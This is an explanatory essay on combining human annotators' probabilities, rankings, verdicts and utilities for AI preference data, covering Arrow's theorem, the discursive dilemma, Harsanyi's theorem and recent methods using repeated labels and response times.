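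Multiplying the opinions recovers the full 200 flips, but it fails if the same people pool repeatedly. Suppose one person flips heads then tails, the other flips tails twice, and they multiply their opinions after each round. The first round's flips are counted twice, so the pair believe what they would if a third of all flips had been heads, when the true share was a quarter. Geometric pooling gets the share of heads right, though it still understates the number of flips.

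A later paper, *Jeffrey Pooling* (Pettigrew and Weisberg, 2025), makes a stronger case for multiplying. In its example, a voter gives a candidate a 40% chance and then reads an equally well-informed columnist who says 80%. The voter pools the two figures, adjusts other political opinions to fit, and moves on to a column about another race. It seems that the order in which the voter reads the columns shouldn't matter. Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that only multiplicative pooling guarantees that it won't, among rules that treat both people alike, change smoothly, rise when the voter's own forecast rises and leave two forecasts of 50% at 50%. Multiplicative pooling gives the voter a new forecast of 73%, while linear pooling gives 60%. Pettigrew and Weisberg don't recommend multiplicative pooling for every situation, and they grant that order sometimes should matter.

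So even for beliefs, no single average is right for every group, and choosing one requires knowing what each member knows. That may be hard to find out, but it is a question of fact, like whether the two forecasters saw the same flip of the coin.

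## Why do the same rules work for probabilities and fail for preferences?

With more than two possible worlds, linear pooling is the only way to combine probabilities that satisfies eventwise independence and preserves unanimity. Annotators, however, usually give rankings or yes/no verdicts. For rankings, and for verdicts with enough logical connections between them, the only rules that meet similar conditions put one person in charge. Yet the conditions seem just as sensible here as they do for probabilities. A developer might want the group's verdict on a response's safety to depend only on individual verdicts about its safety, and might want the group to accept whatever everyone accepts.

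### Three annotators and a cycle

Suppose three responses all give the right dose of paracetamol, but A is blunt, B is sympathetic and C is thorough. Three annotators rank them:

| Annotator | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Annotators 1 and 3 prefer A to B, annotators 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and annotators 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Social choice theorists call this pattern a Condorcet cycle. The group has no favourite even though each annotator does, because whichever response a developer picks, two of the three annotators prefer the same alternative.

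If the developer holds knockout rounds instead, the winner depends on their order. C wins if the first round is A against B, A wins if it is B against C, and B wins if it is C against A.

The economist Kenneth Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, pointed to the same pattern in the US Congress of the time, where the options were no federal aid to schools, aid to public schools only, and aid to both public and parochial schools. He asked whether some rule other than majority voting would avoid the problem.

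### Arrow's theorem

Arrow proved that when there are more than two options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking meets all five of his conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the modern version of these conditions and the main objections to each.

Unrestricted domain requires the rule to give a result for every combination of rankings that people might submit. Counting ties, there are 13 ways to rank three options, so three annotators can produce 13³ = 2,197 combinations. Arrow imposed the condition because we have to choose a rule before we know what people want. When we do know something in advance, the condition is stronger than necessary. For example, if selfish people are dividing a pie, the rule doesn't need to cover rankings in which someone prefers a smaller slice for themselves.

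Social ordering requires the result to be a ranking, possibly with ties. Majority voting fails this condition because it can produce cycles. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that even if ties can be intransitive, so that the group could be indifferent between A and B and between B and C but still prefer A to C, the remaining rules all give power to an oligarchy. Its members get their way when they agree, and each can veto a strict group preference that goes against their own.

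The Pareto condition is another name for unanimity: the group must prefer A to B if everyone does.

Non-dictatorship requires that no one person's strict preferences always become the group's. This definition can count someone with no real power as a dictator. The encyclopedia's example is Zelig, who sits on a committee of three and always adopts the preferences of whoever sits closest. Zelig is on the winning side of every majority vote and so meets the definition. But unrestricted domain excludes this case, because it requires the rule to handle rankings in which Zelig disagrees with everyone else.

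Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the counterpart of eventwise independence. It requires the group's ranking of A against B to depend only on how each person ranks A against B. Majority voting satisfies this, but the Borda count does not. Suppose three annotators rank the responses A, B, C and two rank them B, A, C. With two points for each first place and one for each second place, A beats B by 8 points to 7. If the two annotators who favour B move A to last place, B beats A by 7 to 6, although nobody has changed how they rank A against B.

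This is the most disputed condition. The political scientist Gerry Mackie objects that it excludes relevant information. In the 2000 US presidential election, the group's ranking of Gore against Bush would have had to ignore what voters thought of Nader, who was also running. One defence is that rules that violate the condition invite strategic voting. The two annotators in the Borda example could make their favourite win by pretending to dislike A more than they do.

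### How one person ends up in control

*Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Geanakoplos, 2005) gives a proof that needs little more than moving one option up and down in people's rankings. The proof starts with a rule that meets all of Arrow's conditions except, perhaps, non-dictatorship.

Such a rule has to treat every pair of responses alike. Suppose annotators 1 and 3 prefer A to B, annotator 2 prefers B to A, and the group ranks A above B. Now let everyone put C just below B. By the Pareto condition the group ranks B above C, so it must also rank A above C. Annotators 1 and 3 prefer A to C, while annotator 2 prefers C to A. By independence, the group's ranking of A and C depends only on how each annotator ranks those two, so the group ranks A above C whenever the annotators split this way. Repeating the argument for other pairs shows that if a set of annotators can get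 one response ranked above another against everyone else's wishes, they can do it for any pair.

Next, suppose everyone prefers B to A, so the group does too. The annotators then switch to preferring A one at a time. By the end everyone prefers A, so the group must have switched at some point. The pivot is the annotator whose switch changed the group's preference. Together, the pivot and everyone who switched earlier can overrule the rest. Without the pivot, the earlier switchers lose to everyone else.

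Now take any two responses X and Y, and suppose the pivot prefers X to Y. The others can rank X and Y however they like. Place a third response, Z, as follows:

- Annotators who switched before the pivot put Z first.
- The pivot puts Z between X and Y.
- Annotators who switched after the pivot put Z last.

The pivot and the earlier switchers prefer Z to Y, and they can overrule the rest, so the group ranks Z above Y. The pivot and the later switchers prefer X to Z, and they can overrule the earlier switchers, so the group ranks X above Z. Since the group's preferences form a ranking, X must be above Y. By independence, the position of Z can't have affected this, so the pivot gets X above Y whatever everyone else thinks. The same argument works for every pair, so the pivot is a dictator.

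Majority voting avoids this conclusion only because its results don't have to form a ranking. The group can prefer X to Z and Z to Y, and still prefer Y to X.

### Yes/no verdicts

Annotators sometimes judge several qualities of one response instead of ranking several responses. Suppose a response is acceptable exactly if it is both accurate and safe, and three annotators give these verdicts:

| | Accurate? | Safe? | Acceptable? |
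|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Annotator 2 | yes | no | no |
| Annotator 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each annotator is consistent, but the majority finds the response accurate, safe and unacceptable. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, take this pattern from a legal puzzle about a court of three judges. A defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. A majority of the judges may find that there was a valid contract, and a majority may find that the defendant broke it, yet a majority may find the defendant not liable. List and Pettit call the general problem the discursive dilemma.

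Adding criteria can make the conflict worse. For example, a response may also have to be relevant, and each of three annotators may fault it on a different one of the three criteria. The response then passes every criterion by two votes to one, even though all three annotators reject it.

List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. They showed that no rule meeting three conditions can guarantee group verdicts that are complete (the group takes a position on every statement), consistent (it never accepts both a statement and its negation) and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from what it accepts). Universal domain requires the rule to handle any combination of rational individual verdicts. Anonymity requires it to ignore who gave which verdicts. Systematicity requires it to treat all statements the same way, so if the same people accept two statements,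 the group must accept both or reject both.

The proof starts from the table, where two annotators accept "accurate", two accept "safe" and two accept "not acceptable". Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters can matter, so the group must accept all three statements or none of them. Accepting all three is a contradiction, and so is accepting none, which means calling the response inaccurate, unsafe and acceptable. For a larger odd group, we can add annotators in pairs, one who calls the response accurate, safe and acceptable and one who calls it inaccurate, unsafe and not acceptable, and the three counts stay equal. For an even group, an equal split on whether the response is acceptable is enough.

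A group can avoid this problem by giving up one of the requirements. It could vote only on accuracy and safety and work out acceptability from the results, which gives up systematicity. In the example, it would accept a response that two of the three annotators reject. The group also has to agree on which questions to vote on, and people may disagree about which judgments should come first.

The group could instead give up completeness by reaching a verdict only when more than two-thirds of the annotators agree on it. With three statements, this is enough to keep the group consistent. Fewer than a third of the annotators disagree with any one verdict, so at least one annotator agrees with all three, and a consistent person's verdicts can't contradict one another. But every majority in the table is exactly two-thirds, so the group would have no verdict on anything.

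### Which averages stay consistent?

These problems can arise even with numbers, which we can average, unlike yes-or-no answers. In a 2026 example from Dietrich and List, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its gross domestic product (GDP), which is the product of the other two.

| | Output per worker | Workers | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | €116,000 | 25 million | €2,900 billion |
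| Expert 2 | €87,000 | 39 million | €3,393 billion |
| Expert 3 | €106,000 | 26 million | €2,756 billion |
| Average | €103,000 | 30 million | €3,016 billion |

Each expert's output per worker times number of workers equals that expert's GDP estimate, but the averages don't multiply this way. The average output per worker, €103,000, times the average workforce, 30 million, is €3,090 billion, while the average GDP estimate is about €3,016 billion. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which here is about −€74 billion. It is negative because the expert with the lowest estimate of output per worker has the highest estimate of the number of workers. Medians fail too, since the median output per worker and median workforce multiply to €2,756 billion but the median GDP estimate is €2,900 billion.

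If the third quantity had been the sum of the other two, the averages would have agreed, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The rules for probabilities are additive in this way, so if two people's probabilities satisfy them, any weighted average of the two does too.

A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members. The set of coherent probability functions is convex, but the set of consistent estimates of output, workforce and GDP isn't. The set of rankings isn't convex either, because half of "A above B" plus half of "B above A" isn't a ranking.

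Even with probabilities, averaging can break relations that involve multiplication. Suppose two people both think that rain in Plymouth and rain in Phoenix are unrelated. One gives each event 90%, and so gives rain in both cities 81%. The other gives each event 10%, and so gives both 1%. Their averages are 50% for each city and 41% for both, but if the events were unrelated, the probability of both would be 25%. The averaged probabilities are coherent, but they imply that rain in Plymouth is strong evidence of rain in Phoenix, which neither person believes.

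### One theorem for all three kinds of judgment

*Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized* (Dietrich and List, 2017) puts probabilities, verdicts and rankings into one framework. A probability is any number from 0 to 1, and a verdict is either 1 (yes) or 0 (no). A ranking is a set of verdicts on statements such as "A is above B".

They impose two conditions on the aggregation rule. One is independence, now applied to statements of all three kinds. The other is consensus preservation, under which the group is certain of a statement if every member is. When the statements have enough logical connections, the only rules that meet both conditions are weighted averages in which each person has the same weight for every statement.

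For probabilities, the conditions allow any set of weights, which gives linear pooling. For verdicts and rankings, the group's number also has to be 0 or 1. If two people with positive weights disagree, the average can fall strictly between 0 and 1. The only way to prevent this is to give one person a weight of one and everyone else a weight of zero, which makes that person a dictator.

The required strength of the consensus condition depends on how the statements are connected. In the example with accuracy and safety, the group could adopt a rule of accepting a statement only when every annotator accepts it. It would then reject all three statements, which is coherent, and no annotator would be a dictator. This rule satisfies independence and preserves unanimous verdicts, but it fails systematicity because it requires more support for "accurate" than for "not accurate".

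To exclude such rules, Dietrich and List use a stronger condition that also covers conditional judgments. None of the three annotators contradicts the statement "if the response is inaccurate, it is safe", since the only one who finds it inaccurate also finds it safe. The group contradicts it by calling the response both inaccurate and unsafe. The stronger condition leaves only dictatorship. Arrow's theorem requires only the simple Pareto condition for rankings, but Dietrich and List use the stronger one to prove that probabilities about rankings must be averaged linearly.

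### Averaging and then rounding

A majority vote on a yes/no question amounts to counting yes as 1 and no as 0, averaging the votes, and rounding to the nearest whole number. In both earlier examples, the averages are coherent and the rounding causes the contradiction.

For the Condorcet cycle, the average is 2/3 for each of "A above B", "B above C" and "C above A". Any strict ranking makes either one or two of these statements true, so coherent probabilities for them must sum to between 1 and 2. Here they sum to 2, and they are the probabilities we would get by picking one of the three annotators' rankings at random. Rounding turns each of them into 1, which brings the sum to 3, but no ranking makes all three statements true.

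The verdicts average 2/3 for "accurate", 2/3 for "safe" and 1/3 for "acceptable". If two events each have a probability of 2/3, the chance that both happen is at least 2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3, so they are coherent too. Rounding these averages gives 1, 1 and 0.

The three numbers for the cycle are the coordinates of a point in a cube. Six of the cube's eight corners are rankings of A, B and C, and the other two are cycles, one in each direction. Averages of rankings fill a solid region between the six ranking corners. The annotators' average, (2/3, 2/3, 2/3), lies in that region, but the nearest corner is a cycle.

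Hedged language doesn't avoid the problem the way numerical probabilities do. In *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments*, Nagai and Ono (2026) studied groups that judge only what must or may be true, never plain facts. They proved that, for some arrangements of possible worlds, any rule that preserves unanimity and treats acceptance and rejection symmetrically must be a dictatorship. Accepting "this response may be unsafe" is still a yes-or-no judgment, so it can't be averaged with a rejection the way two probabilities can be averaged.

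### Treating comparisons as beliefs

This suggests that we could get around Arrow's theorem by asking for probabilities and not rounding them. Each annotator would state how likely it is that A belongs above B in the correct ranking, instead of choosing between A and B. Dietrich and List show that linear pooling then gives coherent group probabilities for every comparison. It satisfies conditions at least as strong as Arrow's independence and Pareto conditions without making anyone a dictator.

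Suppose annotators must rank three summaries of research on paracetamol and liver damage by how many false statements they contain. There is a correct ranking, though the annotators may be unsure of it, so it makes sense to say that A has a 70% chance of belonging above B. If the pooled probabilities were 2/3 that A belongs above B, 2/3 that B belongs above C, and 2/3 that C belongs above A, the group would be consistent but unsure, with each summary having a one-in-three chance of being the best.

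Dietrich and List point out that this reading requires a fact about which ranking is correct. Arrow had considered a related assumption, that the ranking of two options stays the same however people's values change. He described this as belief in an objective social good "defined independently of individual desires" and associated it with Platonic philosophy. The three annotators may agree on every fact about the blunt, sympathetic and thorough responses and still have different tastes. If no ranking is correct, they have nothing to assign probabilities to.

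Dietrich and List also allow the numbers to represent degrees of preference, but these must still satisfy the same constraints as probabilities. Suppose someone prefers A to B to degree 0.9, B to C to degree 0.9 and C to A to degree 0.4. These sum to 2.2, but probabilities could sum to at most 2 here, so the theorem doesn't apply. It isn't clear why the strengths of a person's tastes should obey that limit. Researchers who study vague preferences usually don't require it, and have mostly found impossibility results like Arrow's.

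We could also replace rankings with utilities, which we can average if everyone's utilities are on a common scale. A reward model also turns comparisons into numbers, but if we fit it to equal numbers of comparisons of each pair in the cycle, it gives A, B and C equal scores, which hides the cycle.

### When one scale is enough

Majority voting can also work if people's rankings are similar in structure. Suppose several responses differ only in length, and each annotator has an ideal length and likes a response less the further it is from that ideal on either side. Such preferences are called single-peaked. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that majority voting always produces a ranking if the number of voters is odd and their preferences are single-peaked along one shared scale. The top-ranked response is the favourite of the median voter, who has as many voters' ideals on one side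 as on the other.

The median favourite beats any shorter response because the median annotator and everyone whose ideal is longer prefer it, and together they are a majority. The same argument works for any longer response. No one is a dictator, because a different annotator may be in the middle next time.

The annotators in the Condorcet cycle don't share such a scale. If preferences over three responses are single-peaked, nobody ranks the middle one last. But annotator 1 ranks C last, annotator 2 ranks A last and annotator 3 ranks B last, so whichever response we put in the middle, someone ranks it last. Morreau (2025) suggests checking this as an exercise in *Notes to Arrow’s Theorem*. The lack of a shared scale isn't surprising when responses differ in bluntness, sympathy and thoroughness all at once.

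An even number of voters can produce inconsistent majority preferences even when every ranking is single-peaked on the same scale. Suppose one annotator ranks the responses C, A, B and another B, C, A. Both rankings are single-peaked along the scale B, C, A. The annotators tie on A against B and on B against C, yet both prefer C to A. Hervé Moulin solved this by adding a "phantom" voter with a fixed single-peaked ranking, which makes the number of voters odd.

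Medians also give people less reason to exaggerate. Suppose three annotators rate how blunt a response should be as 2, 5 and 6 out of 10. The average is 4.3, and the annotator who wants 6 can raise it to 5.7 by claiming to want 10. The median stays at 5. But medians of several connected quantities can be inconsistent with one another, as the GDP example showed. Dietrich and List prove that when three or more issues constrain one another, no rule can always give consistent results, prevent this kind of manipulation, and treat people and competing judgments even-handedly.

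For yes/no verdicts, the useful condition depends on whether we can order the people instead of the responses. List (2002) calls it unidimensional alignment in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*. Suppose we can line up an odd number of annotators so that, for each statement, everyone who accepts it is on one side and everyone who rejects it is on the other. The person in the middle then agrees with the majority on every statement, so the majority's verdicts are as consistent as that person's.

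This could happen if some annotators were stricter than others about everything, but the annotators who judged accuracy and safety can't be lined up this way. Annotator 3 alone finds the response inaccurate, annotator 2 alone finds it unsafe, and annotator 1 alone finds it acceptable. Each would therefore have to stand at an end of the line, which has only two ends. So a panel in which one person is strict about accuracy and another about safety can contradict itself, even if every member applies the same definition of an acceptable response.

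## What would averaging values require?

Arrow's theorem applies to rankings, which don't include how strongly someone prefers one response to another. Utilities include this by giving each outcome a number for how much the person values it. We choose the numbers so that expected utility represents the person's choices under risk.

One way to find these numbers is to offer gambles. In the Condorcet cycle, annotator 1 ranks the blunt response A first, the sympathetic B second and the thorough C last. Give A a utility of 1 and C a utility of 0, then let the annotator choose between B for certain and a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. If they are indifferent when p is 0.9, B's utility is 0.9, so they hardly mind getting B instead of A. Suppose the same procedure gives these numbers for all three annotators:

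| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Annotator 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Annotator 3 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1.2 | 1.9 | 1.2 |

Different majorities still prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. But B has the highest total score, and totals can't form a cycle. We got this result by setting each annotator's best response to 1 and worst to 0, though their choices gave us no basis for doing so.

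### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi published the best-known argument for adding utilities in 1955. Suppose each person's choices between lotteries maximise expected utility, and the group's choices do too. Suppose also that everyone agrees on the probabilities, since the theorem can fail when beliefs differ. Finally, suppose the Pareto condition holds and covers indifference as well, so that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. Harsanyi proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant that affects no choice:

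group utility = w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ + constant

The proof resembles the one for linear pooling. If two lotteries give each person the same expected utility, everyone is indifferent between them, so the group is too. The group's utility therefore depends only on the list of individual utilities. Let W be the function that turns such a list into a group utility. A lottery that yields list x with probability p and list y otherwise gives each person the matching mixture of the two, and the group also maximises expected utility, so

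W(px + (1 − p)y) = pW(x) + (1 − p)W(y)

Only weighted sums plus a constant satisfy this equation. When people's utilities can vary independently, the Pareto condition also rules out negative weights, because a group that gave someone a negative weight could reject a change that benefits everyone.

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to the assumption that the group maximises expected utility. Suppose two people each want a treatment that only one can have, and giving it to either would produce the same weighted total. Harsanyi's group is then indifferent between giving it to the first person and tossing a coin, although many people would say the coin toss is fairer.

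### Whose scale?

Even if we accept all of Harsanyi's conditions, we still need the weights. If we multiply one annotator's utilities by ten, the new numbers represent the same choices. If we also divide that annotator's weight by ten, the group's choices stay the same. So we can't learn from an annotator's choices whether they have large utilities and a small weight or the reverse.

How we scale each person's ratings can decide which response wins. Suppose three annotators rate two responses, A and B, from 0 to 10. One gives A a 10 and B a 2, and the other two each give A a 4 and B a 6. A wins on the raw totals, 18 to 14. If we first rescale each person's ratings so that their worst response gets 0 and their best gets 1, B wins 2 to 1.

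Using the raw totals assumes that a point means the same thing to everyone. Rescaling assumes that the gap between best and worst matters equally to everyone. It also makes the result depend on which responses are on the list. Suppose we add a third response, C, which the first annotator rates 2 and the others rate 0. On the 0–1 scale, each of the other two annotators' ratings of A rises from 0 to 4/6, because A is no longer their worst response. A now beats B by 2.33 to 2, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B and C is nobody's first choice.

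Dietrich and List point out that averaging makes sense only if the scale isn't arbitrary. We can average temperatures in Celsius or in Fahrenheit and get the same answer after conversion. But if it were arbitrary whether to measure an earthquake's severity on a linear or a logarithmic scale, the average of several estimates would have no meaning apart from the scale we picked. Each annotator's utilities are on a separate scale. We can calibrate two thermometers by putting both in boiling water, but we can't calibrate two people's utilities this way because we don't know of any experience that they value equally.

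The economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility theorem still holds if people report utilities but we can't compare them across people. Arrow's independence condition requires the group to compare two responses using only what people reported about those two. We can then stretch and shift a person's utilities to make a preference for A over B as strong or weak as we like, so only its direction has meaning. The utilities therefore add nothing to the rankings, and Arrow's theorem applies.

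Sen also showed that exact comparisons aren't always necessary. In the example with three annotators, the first prefers A by 8 points and the others prefer B by 2 points each. If one of the first annotator's points is worth k of the others' points, A wins whenever 8k is greater than 4, which means k is greater than one half. Someone who thinks k lies between 0.7 and 3 can therefore choose A without settling on an exact value. The 0–1 rescaling favours B because it sets k to one quarter.

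Repeated choices may seem to provide a common unit for different people's utilities. In a Bradley–Terry model of a single person, the utility gap between two responses determines how often that person chooses the better one. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) uses this kind of model for several types of annotator. Each type's choices determine the gaps between its rewards but not their zero point, so adding a constant to one type's rewards shouldn't change the group's ranking. The paper proves that, under weak technical assumptions, only weighted sums of the types' rewards guarantee this.

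That excludes the rule of picking the response whose lowest rating is highest. In the example, this rule picks A, whose lowest rating is 4, over B, whose lowest is 2. If we add 10 to both of the first annotator's ratings, A's lowest rating stays at 4 and B's rises to 6, so the rule picks B, although A still leads by 4 on raw totals.

Shirali and colleagues prefer equal weights, but say the choice is ultimately a social and policy question. Their unit also equates how consistently annotators choose with how strongly they care. A careful annotator who slightly prefers A may choose it 99 times out of 100, while a distracted one who cares a lot may choose it only 80 times. The model would give the careful annotator the larger gap between the two options.

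### What comparisons hide

Even if we could put everyone's utilities on one scale, developers would still have to learn them from labels. Say that 60% of people gain 1 from getting response y instead of the current response, and 40% lose 3. The average change is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so y makes things worse on average. If the 40% lose only 1, the average is +0.2 and y is an improvement. When everyone picks the response they prefer, both populations split 60–40 in favour of y. More annotators would measure that split more precisely, but would not show which population it came from.

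Random variation in people's choices reveals something about how strong their preferences are, but not enough to average their values. The link function F turns a person's utility gap into a probability of choosing y. The pooled data give the average of F(gap), but we need the average gap. Halpern and colleagues report that, unless F is linear, we can always construct two populations with the same pooled choices and different average gaps.

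The reason is the logistic link in the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose a quarter of people prefer y by 6, so each picks it 99.8% of the time, and the rest prefer the alternative by 1, so each picks y 27% of the time. Then y wins about 45% of comparisons, and its average advantage is 0.25 × 6 − 0.75 × 1 = +0.75. But y would also win about 45% of comparisons if everyone preferred the alternative by 0.2. In both cases, a reward model fitted to the pooled labels scores y about 0.2 below the alternative. The strong preferences have little effect because the logistic curve flattens. Raising a person's preference for y from 1 to 6 adds only 27 percentage points to the chance that they choose it.

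If the link F were linear, the average of F(gap) would equal F of the average gap, and pooled labels would be enough to average values. But a probability can't go above 1, so a link can be linear only over a limited range of gaps. Shirali and colleagues prove a closely related impossibility result in several ways, one of which uses a strengthened version of Arrow's theorem.

### Asking the same person again

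The simplest addition is to ask each annotator the same question more than once. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) analyses what this reveals. Random choice and stable disagreement can produce the same pooled labels, as the 75–25 split over the tone of the paracetamol answer showed. A third possibility is that some people have no preference and are guessing because the form has no "neither" button.

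In a 75–25 split, two labels from different people disagree 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5% of the time. Two labels from the same person disagree just as often if the split comes entirely from random choice, and never if it comes entirely from stable disagreement between people. The difference between the two disagreement rates measures how much of the split is stable. Letting people abstain shows how many have no preference.

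The researchers tested this only on data simulated from their own model, which assumes that a person's second answer is independent of the first once we know their tastes. Real annotators may remember their first answer. Someone who picks A every time may also care very little about it, so repeating the question isn't enough to measure how strongly people hold their preferences.

With a stronger model, developers can get more from several labels. Suppose one annotator prefers y by 6 and three others prefer the alternative by 1, as in the earlier population, and each chooses independently according to the Bradley–Terry model. For each person, the odds of picking y are the exponential of their gap. The odds that all four pick y, as opposed to all four picking the alternative, are the product of those individual odds:

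e⁶ × e⁻¹ × e⁻¹ × e⁻¹ = e³

That is about 20 to 1, and the exponent is the sum of the gaps. So if developers collect a label from every type of annotator and keep only the unanimous cases, they can recover the average gap that pooling the labels obscures. But these four people would all agree only about 2% of the time. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any method that trains the policy directly on such labels can find the right policy only by discarding the disagreements.

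The researchers tried the method on an existing dataset of chatbot conversations, which they relabelled using three simulated types who liked long, short and medium-length text respectively. Ordinary reward learning matched the true average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, and learning from unanimous labels raised this to 93.9%. When they trained the policy directly, unanimous labels raised the figure from 67.4% to 71.7%. They kept sampling labels for each pair until the three types agreed, which would be expensive with real people.

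### Different questions for different people

Developers could also vary the questions. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) represents each annotator's taste as an arrow. For example, if responses differ only in bluntness and length, someone who likes blunt, short answers has an arrow pointing towards more bluntness and less length. The difference between two responses is also a direction, and the annotator picks whichever response lies further along their arrow.

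Suppose we ask about pairs in random directions and record the direction of each choice. The parts perpendicular to a person's arrow cancel by symmetry, so their choices average to a shorter copy of that arrow, about 0.64 times as long when there are two qualities. Averaging over many people gives a shorter copy of the average arrow, even if each person answers only once. The average arrow is enough to find the response with the highest average utility.

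This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because the method adds assumptions. Utilities must be linear in the qualities, and developers must be able to produce a pair of responses that differ in any chosen direction. Every arrow must also have the same length. This is another way of rescaling everyone's utilities, and it makes a person who barely cares about any of the qualities count as much as someone who cares intensely.

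One answer per person doesn't reveal how much people's utilities vary. If half the annotators love blunt answers and half hate them, every comparison splits evenly. The same happens if half love long answers and half hate them. But suppose each person answers two questions in which the responses differ only in bluntness. A person's two answers will always match in the first population, but only by chance in the second. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the entire distribution of arrows. They also prove that one question per person is enough if it asks whether the person *strongly* prefers one response and "strongly" means the same to everyone.

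If we care about inequality as well as the average, we need to know how utilities are distributed. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but multiplying the utilities ranks the first response higher. Ge and colleagues also consider subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the average.

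Another option is to show annotators three responses and ask them to choose the best. Suppose two responses are blunt, one is sympathetic, and annotators split evenly on every pair. If tastes for the three are unrelated and equally variable, each will be the favourite of a third of the annotators. If the two blunt responses are so alike that each annotator values them almost equally, the sympathetic one will be the favourite of nearly half. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that best-of-three choices reveal the average utilities and how they vary together, while pairwise choices cannot. The proof assumes that utilities follow a joint normal distribution with a fixed overall scale.

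The assumption that utilities are normally distributed partly replaces interpersonal comparison. If we multiplied the utilities of everyone who prefers the sympathetic response by ten, those people would make the same choices from any set of three, but the averages would change. The model rules this out by assumption, because the utilities would no longer follow a normal distribution.

### Speed and strength

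People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use this to estimate the average utility gap from anonymous comparisons. They adopt the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person's leaning wanders at random but drifts towards the response they value more. The speed of the drift, v, is the utility gap. The person chooses when the leaning reaches a boundary at +b or −b. If we ignore the time taken, the chance of choosing y is

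1 / (1 + exp(−2bv))

which is the Bradley–Terry formula again. But time adds information. Consider the population in which a quarter strongly prefer y and the rest mildly prefer the alternative. With b equal to 1, the model implies that the first group will decide in a little over a third of the time the second group takes, on average. If everyone mildly preferred the alternative, there would be no such fast group.

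Echenique and colleagues prove that, if we know b, a formula can turn each choice and its response time into an unbiased estimate of that person's gap. They estimate b from the fastest responses. With enough data, the average of these estimates approaches the true average gap, even if each annotator answers only once and nobody records who they are.

A test of the method used 13,793 decisions by 98 people choosing between a small immediate reward and a larger later one. The aim was to recover the group's average trade-off between money and delay from a random sample of anonymous choices. On a measure where 1 means a perfect match in direction, the ordinary Bradley–Terry estimate levelled off at about 0.993 to 0.994, and the response-time estimate reached about 0.998 with 5,000 choices. The response-time estimate was better, but the Bradley–Terry estimate was already close.

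Comparing two long chatbot answers may be a harder test, because some of the recorded time reflects the answers' length and the annotator's reading speed. The method also assumes that everyone has the same boundary b. A cautious annotator, who needs more evidence before choosing, will look like someone with a weaker preference. Echenique and colleagues suggest adjustments for both problems. They also note that standard preference datasets don't yet include response times, although these would be easy to record.

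### Ratings

We could ask people how strongly they feel, and even coarse answers can help. *Awareness of Voter Passion Greatly Improves the Distortion of Metric Social Choice* (2019) considers elections in which we know which voters prefer one candidate by a factor of at least about 2.4. With two candidates, this information lowers the worst-case guarantee on voters' total dissatisfaction from 3 times the lowest possible to 1.83 times. Knowing only which voters have extreme preferences helps much less.

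Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, studied how to get the most from a small number of raters. They had 39 crowdworkers in Thailand answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale, then converted the answers to coarser scales. They used some workers' answers to predict how the others' answers were distributed. On a five-point scale, a trained model matched a simple averaging method with about 44% fewer raters, but with yes/no answers it had almost no advantage.

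The simple method predicts what share of people will give a rating of 2 or less by counting how many raters did so and adjusting the result towards a prior estimate. It treats a 3 and a 5 alike because both are above 2. The trained model can use the difference between a 3 and a 5, but yes/no answers contain no such difference.

These predictions are about the distribution of ratings, not utilities. A policy on abortion and a policy on traffic might both have 60% approval, and a finer rating scale could show that opinions on abortion cluster at the extremes. But we still wouldn't know whether two people who both answer 5 care equally about the policy.

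### Why honesty is easier to reward in forecasts

So far, everyone has reported their preferences honestly. With forecasts, we can give people a reason to do so. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is p but reports q, and we charge them the squared error once we know whether it rained. They expect to pay

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term doesn't depend on the report, and the second is zero only if q equals p. A forecaster who believes 70% expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying so and 0.30 for saying 100%. Statisticians call a penalty with this property a proper scoring rule. The rule works because the forecast can be checked against tomorrow's weather. But when an annotator rates a blunt response 10 out of 10, no later event can show that their true rating was 6.

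If we average the ratings, annotators can gain by exaggerating. In the earlier example, A beat B on raw totals by 18 to 14. If the two annotators who prefer B report 0 for A and 10 for B instead of 4 and 6, B wins by 22 to 10. The first annotator can respond by lowering B from 2 to 0, but B still wins by 20 to 10. Every rating is now 0 or 10, so the ratings contain no more information about intensity than a majority vote would.

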